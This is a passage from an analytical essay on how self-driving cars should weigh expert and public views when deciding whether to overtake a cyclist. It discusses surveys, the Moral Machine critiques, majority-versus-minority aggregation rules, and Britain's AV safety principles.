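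But these answers can't show how well the expert catalogues cover public expectations, because the open questions asked what came to mind about self-driving vehicles, and whether and why companies should develop them. Tennant, Stilgoe and colleagues (2025), in *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US*, analysed the replies and found that people wrote mostly about their hopes and, more often, their concerns for safety. Other replies mentioned job losses or the value of AVs to disabled people, which bear on whether to have AVs at all rather than on driving decisions such as when to overtake.

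### Cyclist scenes shown to only one group

A section of the UK survey that the experts never saw covered a situation similar to the cyclist scene. Tennant and colleagues showed 345 cyclists and 418 drivers a picture of a cyclist on a residential street and asked each group its own set of questions. Among the cyclists, 85 percent said that drivers often pass too close in such places, and 86 percent of the drivers said the same of other drivers. The two groups seem to recognise the same problem, although "too close" may mean a different distance to each. Forty-five percent of the cyclists said they would feel safer with an AV behind them than with a human driver, while 24 percent disagreed.

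The drivers also saw a drawback to caution, with 71 percent expecting passengers or other road users to become frustrated if AVs took longer than humans to deal with the cyclist. Suryana's experts raised the same concern about holding up traffic, which is weak evidence that the catalogue covers the public's concerns. But the drivers may expect frustration without thinking it justifies a closer pass or a broken rule, and the survey did not test that trade-off.

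*Triangulating the future* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) also involved only experts. It combined a review of earlier research, group interviews and a survey to develop 20 scenes in which cyclists meet AVs. The interviews were with eight researchers, four in the Netherlands and four in Norway, and seven of the eight were psychologists. The same researchers answered the survey, rating how likely each scene was to end in an accident and how common it was or would become. They considered right-turning vehicles, opening car doors and more complex situations the most dangerous.

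Agreement between the interviews and the survey would therefore show only that the researchers were consistent with themselves. Their 20 scenes, which include overtaking, would still be useful for comparing the researchers with ordinary cyclists, who might well rate the dangers differently.

No study found so far has compared the responses of AV experts and a sample of the public to the same specific driving scenes, and none has tested the thirteen-category catalogue on the public. AV companies may have made such comparisons privately without publishing them.

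## Deciding how much authority each source has

Comparing experts with the public can't show whose view an AV should follow when they disagree. In the surveys by Tennant and colleagues, the experts were much more willing than the British public to let AVs break traffic rules. If the two groups disagreed in the same way about the car behind the cyclist, a company would have to decide whose view should have more authority, and more interviews or choice tasks would not settle that.

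### Arguments for the public

One argument starts from who bears the risk:

1. An AV's rule for overtaking puts particular people at risk, such as the cyclist and anyone coming the other way.
2. People should have a say in rules that put them at risk.
3. Therefore cyclists and oncoming drivers should have a say in when AVs overtake.

Few would reject this conclusion, but it doesn't specify what "a say" means. It can't mean a veto, because every car endangers someone who never agreed to the risk. The argument also supports asking the people at risk rather than a national sample. Most people in a national sample rarely cycle on roads with a double line, so most answers would come from people who face little of the danger.

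A separate argument is that a rule achieves little if people won't use cars that follow it. Zackova and Romportl cite a finding by Bonnefon and colleagues that people opposed laws requiring AVs to sacrifice their passengers and would be less willing to buy an AV under such laws. If AVs crash less often than human drivers, a rule that discourages people from buying them could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

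This is a good reason to find out what people will tolerate, but tolerance can change, as it did with compulsory seat belts, and people may tolerate an unfair rule. The argument also favours customers, because a robotaxi passenger who hates waiting behind cyclists can switch companies, while a cyclist can't opt out of meeting AVs. Waymo's reported remark that customers expect to get out in bike lanes is an appeal to acceptance. Acceptance and exposure to risk are both arguments for listening to "the public", but in the cyclist scene acceptance favours the passenger and exposure to risk favours the cyclist.

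Another argument people make for consulting the public is that many trade-offs have no technical answer. Awad and colleagues give an example in which conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One AV program would reduce the deaths to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both programs save 80 lives, and although engineers can estimate these numbers, they cannot determine by measurement which program is better.

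Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that a machine should combine many people's opinions, since even ethicists disagree. That disagreement isn't enough to support their conclusion, because a parliament or a court could also decide questions that experts can't settle by calculation. Some answers can also be better than others even when there is no technical answer. For example, the second program spares 79 of the 80 passengers but only one of the 20 cyclists. Cyclists could object that they get almost none of the benefit, and that objection would have force even if a majority preferred the program.

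### From what people prefer to what is right

The philosopher John Harris is the fiercest critic of the Moral Machine. Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, reconstructs the case for it in four steps:

1. Researchers find out what the public would prefer to happen in a crash.
2. They present the result to buyers and manufacturers as both popular and the best solution.
3. They treat the public's agreement as a moral licence.
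4. Manufacturers may therefore program vehicles to spare or condemn people outside them when this preserves the vehicle and its occupants.

Harris rejects all four steps, but the one from agreement to licence matters most for everyday driving. A survey may show that 60 percent of people prefer the wide pass across the double line. That supports the conclusion that the car *ought* to make that pass only if cars ought to do what most people prefer, and no survey can establish that. Harris compares the method to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would like.

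LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, finds the same shift in the research. Awad said the original purpose of the Moral Machine was purely descriptive, but later work proposed using its data to automate decisions. LaCroix objects that this uses a record of opinions as a test of whether an algorithm acts morally.

Defenders have two replies. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) points out that the comparison with a flat earth assumes a single moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone believes, which relativists deny. Others, such as the political philosopher David Miller, think that a theory of justice must partly fit what ordinary people believe about justice. Relativism would not settle the cyclist scene, however, because someone would still have to choose between cyclists' beliefs and commuters'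 beliefs.

The other reply is that the researchers claim less than Harris supposes. According to Paulo and colleagues, Bonnefon says the project never aimed to decide by poll what ought to be done, all things considered. Awad and colleagues would leave regulation to policy experts, who should know what citizens prefer and be ready to justify any departure from it. Harris's criticism doesn't defeat that position, since preferences then inform the decision without justifying it. But Awad and colleagues also suggest that policy experts who can't agree might use citizens' preferences as a tie-breaker. If experts are split over the double line, public opinion would then decide the matter, and someone would have to explain why it should.

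Harris also accuses the researchers of neglecting the law. He cites an 1884 English case in which two shipwrecked sailors faced murder charges for killing a cabin boy to stay alive. Paulo and colleagues reply that legislatures can change laws, and that public preferences may properly influence those changes as long as the new laws respect fundamental rights. A legislature could amend the ban on crossing a double line for AVs, but under a constitution that protects life it could not let AVs treat cyclists' lives as expendable because most voters drive.

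### Minorities and uninformed answers

Trying to give everyone equal influence can still leave a minority with very little. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal to average everyone's weights and program the average into the car. They imagined a majority and a minority, with the minority making up a share $\alpha$ of the population and everyone within each group agreeing. Each group's weights form an arrow. The two arrows are equally long, and the angle $\varphi$ between them measures how much the groups differ. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups disagree on a fraction $\varphi/180°$ of choices.

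The averaged arrow lies between the two, at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\psi = \frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{(1-\alpha)+\alpha\cos\varphi}.$$

The minority gets its way in a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of the disputed choices. For a minority of 20 percent, the model gives these results:

| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 18% |
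| Half | 16% |
| Two thirds | 12% |
| Five sixths | 6% |

The minority therefore does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. These figures assume that people answer honestly. If the members of each group can coordinate to exaggerate their views, the majority can move the average exactly to its own position. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever such a contest has a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute. Ordinary survey respondents don't coordinate like this, but a company's customers or a campaign group might.

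Averaging still serves a minority better than a separate majority vote on every choice, which this minority would always lose. But a proportionate share may be the wrong standard. If a fifth of the population cycles, it isn't obvious that cyclists should win only a fifth of the disputes about how close a car may pass them. A general survey may also include too few disabled pedestrians to measure what they want. If a robotaxi blocks a kerb ramp that a wheelchair user needs, that person has a strong claim, but it hardly affects an average.

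Paulo and colleagues accept that a majority shouldn't decide when its preference is directed against an identifiable minority for dubious reasons. In other cases, they say, ignoring the majority would mean a tyranny of the moral few. But the exception could apply to many everyday driving decisions. Cyclists are an identifiable minority, and almost every question about overtaking them sets their interests against those of a larger group. Whether the exception applies then depends on whether the majority's reasons are dubious, and a list of people's choices doesn't include their reasons.

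Observed behaviour is also a risky guide. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) cites research suggesting that drivers may be more or less likely to yield at a crossing depending on the pedestrian's age, race and gender. Software that imitated those drivers would reproduce any such discrimination.

The philosopher Hubert Etienne objects that most respondents have not thought about the question. Rigley (2022), summarising his critique in *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, quotes his claim that "aggregating individual uninformed beliefs does not produce any common reasoned knowledge". Visitors to the Moral Machine gave their first reaction, whereas people normally reason and debate when they face a serious moral question. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the University of Oxford's abstract of a talk by Etienne, describes theories of computational social choice,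 which combine many people's preferences by algorithm, as a great danger for democracies.

Etienne's objection is too strong as a general claim about combining beliefs. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of answering a factual question correctly, and they answer independently, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. But people who share a misconception don't answer independently. If most respondents wrongly believe that an AV can see round a bend, a larger sample won't correct the mistake. For a question about values, such as how much delay a wider pass is worth, there may be no correct answer for the majority to find. Etienne's objection then amounts to saying that people should hear each other's reasons before they answer, which they don't do in an ordinary choice experiment.

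Anyone who defers to the public also depends on specialists to report its views accurately, and specialists disagree about which of two opposite policies the public supported in Bigman and Gray's second survey. Paulo and colleagues report that 81.6 percent of respondents wanted a car to save the larger group, even though they could have asked for equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review of a later book by Paulo and Kirchmair, thinks the figure has been reversed and that 81.6 percent chose equal treatment. Paulo and colleagues are probably right. In the first survey, 39.7 percent chose equal treatment on this question, and the second survey's wording made equality less attractive for age and gender, so a jump to 81.6 percent would be surprising.

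### Arguments for experts

The simplest argument for experts also has two premises:

1. A good rule for overtaking depends on its consequences, the law and what the car can do.
2. Experts know more about these things than the public.
3. Therefore experts are better placed to choose the rule.

Scale strengthens the case. Himmelreich observes that a single left turn across traffic carries a negligible risk, but that small risks add up to a significant number of injuries across a large fleet. If each pass over a double line had a one in ten million chance of a head-on crash, no passenger would notice the danger, but a fleet that made a million passes a week would average one crash every ten weeks.

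Experts can also identify preferences that cars can't carry out. Hölzer notes that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people ahead. An AV instructed to spare the young often couldn't identify them. Experts can also notice contradictions, such as a policy that requires the car to keep a two-metre gap and stay within the line while passing in a lane too narrow to do both.

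None of this shows how many seconds of delay should justify the risk of a crash every ten weeks. The conclusion assumes that only consequences, law and feasibility matter, but how the consequences are weighed matters too. Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, only three of whom listed ethics among their fields. The panel's authority on how AVs work therefore doesn't automatically extend to what AVs should give up.

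Expert judgement is still worth seeking when experts disagree, just as a patient does better to ask a doctor than a passer-by even though doctors disagree. But when a panel splits, its members' expertise doesn't settle which side to follow, and a company can choose the side it likes. Commercial interest makes this more worrying. One of the panel's industry members gave "driving strategy, business development" as a field. A job in industry doesn't prove bias, and people who build AVs know things that outsiders don't. But their employers may gain from shorter trips while cyclists bear the risk, so a regulator should ask for evidence that others can check instead of relying on industry experts' judgement alone.

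### Whether anyone is an expert in morality

If some people had better moral judgement than others, a company could add them to its panel to fill the gap. In *Moral Experts* (1972), which philosophers still debate, Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers have this advantage because they have practice in spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can spend their working day gathering facts and thinking about them. He thought it would be surprising if they did not generally reach better-founded conclusions than other people.

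David Archard disagreed in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011). He argued that modern moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers who anchor their theories in those precepts can't claim to know them better than others do. He did not rely on disagreement among philosophers, which he considered a poor objection. He added that even if philosophers have some limited expertise, respect for autonomy and democracy gives them reason not to want deference.

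John-Stewart Gordon rejected Archard's argument in a 2014 reply. One weakness of the argument is that some people are better than others at working out what follows from the same precepts. Nearly everyone agrees that you shouldn't endanger others for your own convenience. It takes more thought to decide whether that principle rules out following a cyclist closely for ten minutes, or whether a very small risk counts as endangering someone.

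Experiments give Singer little support. Paulo and colleagues quote Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise reduces the influence of framing and question order on moral judgements. So there is no good reason to treat a philosopher's first reaction to the cyclist video as more reliable than a bus driver's. But Singer's case rests on argument and time to think, which quick judgements don't test well. A philosopher who shows that two of a company's rules conflict may deserve a hearing, and the argument has authority because others can check the reasoning instead of deferring to the philosopher.

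### Authority from a fair procedure

Himmelreich thinks that moral theory and survey data both fall short because the decision is a collective one. His position comes down roughly to this:

1. People disagree, for good reasons, about how to balance safety against travel time.
2. A fleet's software imposes one balance on everybody who shares the road with it.
3. Imposing a rule on people who reasonably disagree with it requires legitimate authority.
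4. Neither being right nor having majority support is enough for that authority.
5. Therefore the balance should come from a procedure and institutions that people have reason to accept even when they lose.

He uses the example of eating meat to illustrate the claim that being right isn't enough. Even if everyone agreed that it was wrong, a private company might still have no authority to regulate it. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) raises the same question for future AV designers, who should ask what entitles them to decide how risk is distributed. It suggests an approach based on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires rules to have a justification that people with different values could accept. The justification "a long queue leads to dangerous overtaking further back" could meet that standard, but "cyclists matter less than we do" would not.

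The procedural view gives a fairly definite answer in the cyclist scene. A road authority with legal powers painted the double line, so the AV should not cross it until somebody with similar powers changes the rule or makes an exception. The six experts who recommended overtaking would have to persuade lawmakers rather than programmers. However, lawmakers wrote the rule for human drivers, who often break it without penalty. If AVs obey it strictly, they may cause longer queues than anyone expected, and an old rule is weak evidence of what a legislature would decide now.

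Procedures can also go wrong as surveys do. Cyclists can lose a vote in a legislature as easily as they can be outnumbered in a survey sample, and companies can lobby legislators. Protecting cyclists then requires rights that limit what the procedure may decide, but people disagree about those rights too. They may also disagree about which procedure to use, such as a statewide or a city vote, since voters across California might accept stops in bike lanes that San Francisco's residents would reject.

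No legislature has time to vote on every setting in an AV, so it would have to delegate most of them to an agency, whose staff would need engineers to estimate the risks and surveys to learn what people want. Himmelreich lists regulation, stakeholder participation and public deliberation as ways to make corporate decisions more democratic, but leaves the details open. The procedural view explains why neither experts nor survey respondents should have the last word, but decision-makers still need information from both.

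### Dividing the questions

A workable compromise is to let different people lead on different kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Example behind the cyclist | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and feasibility | How often does a car come round the bend during a pass? | Experts, with evidence that others can check |
| Rights and legal limits | What is the smallest gap the AV may ever leave? | Legislatures, regulators and courts |
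| Trade-offs within those limits | How long should the AV wait in order to pass half a metre wider? | The public, above all the people affected |
| Personal ride preferences | How warm should the cabin be, and how early should the car warn of braking? | The passenger |

Dividing questions between experts and the public avoids the worst mistakes, such as using an opinion poll to determine how far a sensor can see or letting engineers alone decide how much a cyclist's comfort matters. But people can still dispute which group should answer a given question.

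Claims about feasibility often rest on an unstated choice about money. Hölzer explains that sensors have more trouble detecting small objects, including children, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. Engineers can reduce these problems but not remove them. When a company says its car can't reliably detect a child on a small bicycle, it may mean it can't do so at the price it wants to charge. Hölzer leaves it to policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, which is a question about values even when the cause is technical.

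Personal preferences raise a similar problem. *What should AI see?* (2022) describes Jason Millar's comparison of crash settings to end-of-life decisions in medicine, which doctors leave largely to the patient. It also cites a European Commission expert group that recommended giving AV users real choices, beyond "take-it-or-leave-it" consent. Himmelreich would likewise let passengers set some of the driving parameters. But a patient who refuses treatment mostly risks their own life, while a passenger who chooses a brisker driving style may take space from a cyclist. Braking falls somewhere between personal matters such as cabin temperature and shared ones such as passing distance, because a car that slows very gently has to start earlier and may hold up the traffic behind it.

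The hardest disputes are about rights and legal limits, because setting a limit requires a value judgement. The Moral Machine did not vary the victims' race, and according to *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), leaving it out was itself an ethical choice. That choice was surely right, but the researchers had to make it before they collected any answers, so the answers could not have justified it. Germany's ethics commission also ruled out age, which many survey respondents want a car to consider. People who think age is a matter of equal rights will say the commission was right to overrule those respondents, while people who see it as a trade-off will say the public should have decided, not a few appointees.

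The same dispute can arise over passing distance. With a legal minimum of 1.5 metres, the public could still weigh a wider gap against a longer delay. If the legislature raised the minimum to 2.0 metres, the widest gap in the cyclist experiment, respondents would have no distances left to choose between.

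## Combining expert judgement with public preferences

Even when everyone agrees on whether experts or the public should lead on each kind of question, someone still has to combine the answers into one decision for the car. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead from the same evidence to different decisions about what the car should do when it is behind the cyclist.

The invented weights from the earlier example make the differences easy to see. Each second of delay counts −0.02, each metre of passing distance +1.2 and a full line crossing −0.8. After 10 seconds behind the cyclist, the AV can squeeze past inside the lane at 1.0 metre or cross the line and pass at 2.0 metres. It can also stay behind until the next legal passing place, which costs the passenger $D$ seconds:

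$$V_{\text{close}} = 1.2 \times 1.0 - 0.02 \times 10 = 1.0$$

$$V_{\text{wide}} = 1.2 \times 2.0 - 0.8 - 0.02 \times 10 = 1.4$$

$$V_{\text{stay}} = c - 0.02D$$

The constant $c$ covers everything people like or dislike about staying behind, apart from the delay. Suppose it is 2.0 for 70 percent of the public and 3.0 for the other 30 percent. The first group (the "30-second group") prefers the wide pass once the delay exceeds 30 seconds, because $(2.0 - 1.4)/0.02 = 30$. The second group (the "80-second group") would wait up to 80 seconds.

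### An expert list with public weights

The most common method has three steps:

1. Experts list the reasons that should count.
2. Researchers turn the reasons into attributes with levels.
3. A choice experiment with the public supplies the weights.

Gros and colleagues worked roughly this way in Utrecht, with attributes from biomedical ethics and moral psychology and weights from students' choices. Martínez-Buelvas, Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions and support for policies enhancing safety and justice in connected*, also started with experts, but asked the public for ratings instead of choices. They interviewed specialists from universities, government and transport operations, drew up 15 policies for AVs and vulnerable road users, and had 384 Australian residents rate each one from 1 to 7. Five of the policies show the range:

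| Policy | Average willingness to support it |
|---|---|
| AVs must first prove that they can drive safely around vulnerable road users | 5.69 |
| AVs must slow down by 20 km/h where they share the road with pedestrians and cyclists | 4.47 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists who block a private AV must pay a fine | 3.71 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists must carry devices that help AVs detect them | 3.32 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists must wear reflective materials | 3.16 |

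Several ideas on the experts' list would have shifted the work of staying safe onto cyclists and pedestrians. The ratings showed that, on average, the public didn't want them, which the list alone would not have revealed. But, as with any rating scale, respondents could give a high score without giving anything up. They gave an average of 5.15 to a rule that sensors must detect every vulnerable road user with 100 percent accuracy at all times, which would keep AVs off the road indefinitely.

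The main fault of this method is that people can weigh only the reasons on the list. This shows when they keep giving an unlisted reason in their open answers. In Utrecht, participants asked to include damage to the car and social status, both of which the researchers had removed to keep the experiment simple.

Omitting a factor can also distort the weights on the others, as it could with passing speed. If the experts forget the drivers queuing behind the AV, respondents who imagine a queue will be less keen on staying behind, and the AV will overtake too readily on an empty road.

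### Limits first, trade-offs inside them

In another method, experts or lawmakers first set limits. The software removes every option that breaks one and ranks the rest by the public's weights. The Utrecht formula has this structure, because it applies its harm-first rule before any weights.

A legal minimum passing distance of 1.5 metres rules out the close pass. This makes no difference while the wide pass is possible, because the wide pass already scores higher. But if plastic posts along the centre line blocked the wide pass and there were no legal minimum, the 30-second group would want the AV to take the close pass once the delay exceeded 50 seconds, and the 80-second group would want the same after 100 seconds. Without a limit, a formula that only adds up weights can justify any degree of closeness if the delay is long enough.

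The survey can make the decision look democratic even when the limits alone determine it. If the law also forbids crossing the double line, the car can only stay behind, and no set of weights can change that. A team can check for this by replacing the public's weights with very different ones. If the car still does the same thing in every scene, the public has had no influence.

The car must also be able to tell whether it is within the limits. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that an AV would have to classify a situation as critical or non-critical in real time, and that mistakes near the boundary could make its decisions inconsistent. A passing distance is easier to measure than a risk of severe injury, so such limits probably suit the cyclist scene better than a crash.

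### Three rules for a divided public

The two groups agree when the delay is under 30 seconds or over 80. For delays in between, the team needs a rule for combining the groups' views.

Under majority rule, the AV follows the 30-second group. Averaging the constants gives $0.7 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times 3.0 = 2.3$, so the AV waits up to 45 seconds. A rule that protects the worst-off group minimizes the largest loss to either group. Losses can be measured in seconds of delay, since both groups give delay the same weight. For example, if the AV stays behind when the delay is 50 seconds, the 30-second group loses the equivalent of 20 seconds.

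| Rule | AV waits up to | Largest loss, 30-second group | Largest loss, 80-second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 30 seconds | 0 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Average | 45 seconds | 15 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Protect the worst-off | 55 seconds | 25 seconds | 25 seconds |

Neither group chose 45 seconds. It may still be a reasonable compromise, but neither group has agreed to it, so the team should ask both whether they could accept it.

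Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If everyone in the 80-second group chose to stay behind so often that the model gave them a constant of 5.0, the average would rise to 2.9 and the AV would wait up to 75 seconds. The limit set by the majority would stay at 30 seconds. Protecting the worst-off is even easier to exploit, because the same exaggeration would raise the limit to 105 seconds. That rule also takes no account of group size, so with honest answers the limit would still be 55 seconds if the 80-second group were one percent of the public.

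"Worst-off" can also refer to the people in the scene rather than the groups in the survey. The cyclist is the most exposed person on that road and could belong to either group. A team that wants to protect cyclists has to ask them whether a car that follows them for 55 seconds is worse than one that crosses the line to pass them.

Majority rule seems acceptable when the losses are small and fall on different people each time. The case for protecting the worst-off is much stronger when the same people lose on every trip, as cyclists might.

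### Voting with a model of each person

A survey can't cover every situation an AV will meet, so Noothigattu and colleagues proposed settling ethical dilemmas by predicting how people would vote on them. Their system uses Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people. It learns a model of each person's preferences from that person's choices, then averages these models into one. When a new dilemma arises, the system uses the averaged model to predict which option the voters would collectively choose.

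In the cyclist case, the summary's choice can differ from the majority's. If the delay is 40 seconds, the 30-second group, with 70 percent of the votes, prefers the wide pass. But the averaged constant of 2.3 gives staying behind a score of 1.5 and passing a score of 1.4, so the AV stays behind the cyclist. The team can check for this fault by comparing the summary's choice with the individual models' votes in a sample of scenes.

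Keeping all the individual models and counting their votes each time would remove the contradiction, but the 80-second group would lose every dispute. The individual models may also be poor, because a Moral Machine session had only 13 scenes, which is very little evidence about how one person weighs nine features.

### Expert estimates as a starting point

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine an expert estimate with survey data. Before the survey, experts give their best estimate and say how uncertain they are about it. The survey then supplies a second estimate with its own uncertainty, and the combined figure gives more weight to whichever is more precise:

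$$m = \frac{m_e/s_e^2 + m_p/s_p^2}{1/s_e^2 + 1/s_p^2}$$

Here $m_e$ and $m_p$ are the experts' and the public's estimates, and $s_e$ and $s_p$ are their standard errors. Suppose the experts think that crossing the line is as bad as 15 seconds of delay, and the survey gives 40 seconds.

| Experts' standard error | Survey's standard error | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 27.5 seconds |
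| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 18 seconds |

These calculations make sense if the experts were predicting the public's answers, but much less sense if they were giving their own view of how bad a crossing is. A larger survey tells the team more about the public, but it doesn't make the experts' view less reasonable, so there is no reason for their influence to shrink as the sample grows. Two confident estimates that hardly overlap are the sign that the experts' own views have been confused with predictions. In the table's last row, the result depends mainly on how certain the experts said they were.

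Gros and colleagues used prior information more modestly, to design their choice tasks, and took the weights from the participants' answers.

Expert priors are better suited to facts. Suppose traffic engineers estimate that an oncoming car appears in one of every 1,000 passes on a stretch of road, and give that estimate as much weight as 1,000 observed passes. If cameras then record 12 oncoming cars in 4,000 passes, the combined estimate is 13 in 5,000, or 2.6 per 1,000. The correction to the engineers' estimate comes from observations of the road, not from an opinion survey.

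### Testing preferences against principles

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and Controversial Novel Technologies*, propose a process for evaluating the reasons behind people's answers, which can't be done with a formula that only combines the answers. A team collects data on public attitudes, compares them with people's behaviour and competing ethical principles, and looks for a policy that reconciles them. The team gives public attitudes more weight where reasonable people disagree than where there is an ethical consensus. The paper applies the process to preferences from the Moral Machine.

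In the cyclist example, the team would ask the 30-second group why they want the AV to pass. Some might say that a car close behind frightens the cyclist, a reason cyclists could accept. Others might say that cyclists shouldn't be on the road. The team would set that reason aside because it denies cyclists an equal claim to the road, and might then settle on a longer wait than the majority's 30 seconds.

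Whoever does the adjusting has a lot of freedom. A team that dislikes AVs breaking the law could find fault with every reason for passing and accept every reason for waiting. This has probably happened if all the discarded answers favour the same side and the final policy matches the organisers' initial view. The organisers can guard against it by writing down their own view beforehand and having a second team work independently from the same answers.

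### Deliberation with scores

In 2024, researchers at the University of Leeds had members of the public do the weighing themselves. *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cass, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight workshops for the UK Energy Research Centre, with 48 participants in all. The researchers recruited people likely to hold strong views, such as vintage car enthusiasts, Tesla owners and people living off the grid, as well as ordinary drivers and non-drivers.

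Participants first discussed a future in which every vehicle drives itself. They then went through a multi-criteria scoring exercise:

1. Choose the options to compare. Nearly every group chose modes of transport, such as private AVs, shared AVs and ordinary buses.
2. Choose the criteria.
3. Give each criterion a weight.
4. Score every option on every criterion.
5. Multiply the scores by the weights and add them up.

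The project also ran a choice experiment with a representative sample, and the three methods produced different results. In the choice experiment, people liked AVs less than conventional cars once features such as cost and travel time were accounted for. In the discussions, participants raised 50 percent more concerns than benefits. Yet in the scoring exercise, AVs mostly scored well, shared AVs generally scored highest, and car enthusiasts often gave buses the highest score.

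In a summary of the study, Cass, Brown and colleagues suggest that rational assessment seemed to overcome participants' own preferences. That may be right, but the exercise may also have left out some preferences. In the discussions, participants mentioned losing the joy of driving more often than any other concern except safety, but the most popular and heavily weighted criteria were safety, affordability, convenience, accessibility and environmental benefit. Someone who loves driving could therefore score a bus highly on all five and still not want to take it.

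The main fault of multi-criteria scoring is that the criteria can miss something that matters to participants, and surprise at the winning option is a sign of this. Car enthusiasts were surprised by their own results. Organisers should ask surprised participants whether they have changed their minds or whether the criteria missed something.

Small changes in the weights can also reverse the result. Suppose a workshop scores the two remaining manoeuvres behind the cyclist out of ten:

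| Criterion | Wide pass | Stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's comfort | 7 | 5 |
| Legality | 2 | 10 |
| Journey time | 9 | 3 |

With weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, staying behind scores 6.1 and the wide pass scores 5.9. If the group moves five percentage points of weight from legality to journey time, the wide pass wins by 6.25 to 5.75. Reporting only the winner would hide how close the decision was.

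### Revising the weights after launch

All these methods produce an answer at one moment, but roads, laws and opinions change. Gros and colleagues propose a repeated process that they call the Socio-Technological Feedback Loop. It has four connected parts:

- **Governance** keeps the rules within legal and moral bounds.
- **Design** turns public preferences into rules for the car.
- **Development** builds the system and checks that it meets those rules.
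- **Operation** adapts the system to local conditions and sends what it learns back to the other three.

The researchers have not yet run the loop with their formula. They plan to start by showing people simulated decisions, with the attributes that counted most and the reasons for the trade-offs, and asking those people whether they agree. If people keep objecting to decisions about legality, for instance, the researchers would change the formula or add an attribute. The weights could differ between countries.

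Showing people the reasoning behind a decision should help them judge more than its outcome, but a persuasive explanation may also lead them to support a poor decision. To measure this effect, researchers could show the explanation to a random half of participants and compare their responses with those of the other half.

A feedback loop can also confirm whatever the car already does. Suppose a company launches with a 45-second wait, and a year later most local residents say that 45 seconds is about right. They may have learned that the wait works well or just grown used to it. If opinion has moved towards 45 seconds only where the AVs operate, the company should ask people what changed their minds before treating the result as approval.

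### From the weights to the steering wheel

The supervision framework that Suryana and colleagues simulated for the cyclist scene determines when a car should reconsider its plan, which a table of weights doesn't do. A planner finds a path and a controller follows it, as in many automated vehicles. A supervisor then scores, from 0 to 1, how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of the policymaker, the cyclist and the driver. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path, and it may temporarily lower the penalty for entering the opposite lane.

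The driver's score stays at 1 for the first 10 seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that it falls with the following time $t$:

$$R_{\text{driver}} = e^{-0.2(t-10)}$$

Without the supervisor, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With it, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds, and the car crossed into the opposite lane, passed the cyclist and arrived in 18 seconds. Under the invented weights, people consider a full crossing as bad as 40 seconds of delay, so they would not think that saving 17 seconds was enough by itself to justify crossing.

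The constants in these formulas contain value judgements. For example, the policymaker's score is $e^{0.2d}$, where $d$ is the car's position relative to the centre line in metres and is negative in the opposite lane. The score falls below 0.7 only when the car is about 1.8 metres over the line, so a car 1.5 metres over would still count as respecting the policymaker's reasons well enough.

The cyclist's score has the opposite problem. As published, the formula would make the score rise above 1 as the car gets closer, which can't be what the researchers intended. With the exponent's sign reversed, a pass at 2.0 metres scores only $e^{0.2(2-8)} = 0.30$, because the formula lowers the score for any distance under 8 metres. The car would have to stay 6.2 metres away to score 0.7, which is impossible when passing on an ordinary two-lane road. Eight metres may be a sensible distance behind a cyclist,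 but a car alongside needs a separate threshold.

Suryana and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds from human data in future. They also say that the framework detects conflicts between people's reasons but does not choose between them. Survey weights could do that in four steps:

1. The supervisor detects that someone's score has fallen too low.
2. The planner proposes the close pass, the wide pass and staying behind.
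3. The 1.5-metre minimum removes the close pass.
4. The software compares the other two, using the team's chosen rule for a divided public.

If the expected delay is 50 seconds, the car passes under majority rule or averaging and stays behind if the rule protects the worst-off.

The driver's score needs fixing first, because it depends on time already lost, whereas a decision about what to do next should depend on the time still to be lost. Suppose the car has followed the cyclist closely for a minute and a legal passing place is five seconds ahead. The driver's score is almost zero, so the supervisor keeps triggering searches for a new path. But both groups would want the car to wait the last five seconds, since passing immediately scores 1.6 and staying behind scores at least 1.9.

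### Britain's statement of safety principles

The British government is combining expert and public evidence. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

The Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, explains where the draft came from. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had spent four years reviewing AV law. Everyone who answered their question about a safety standard wanted AVs to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, so the commissions recommended leaving the standard to the transport secretary. The department then issued an open call for evidence in 2025. The government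 agencies for driving tests and vehicle approval adapted the framework driving examiners use into a list of behaviours for AVs.

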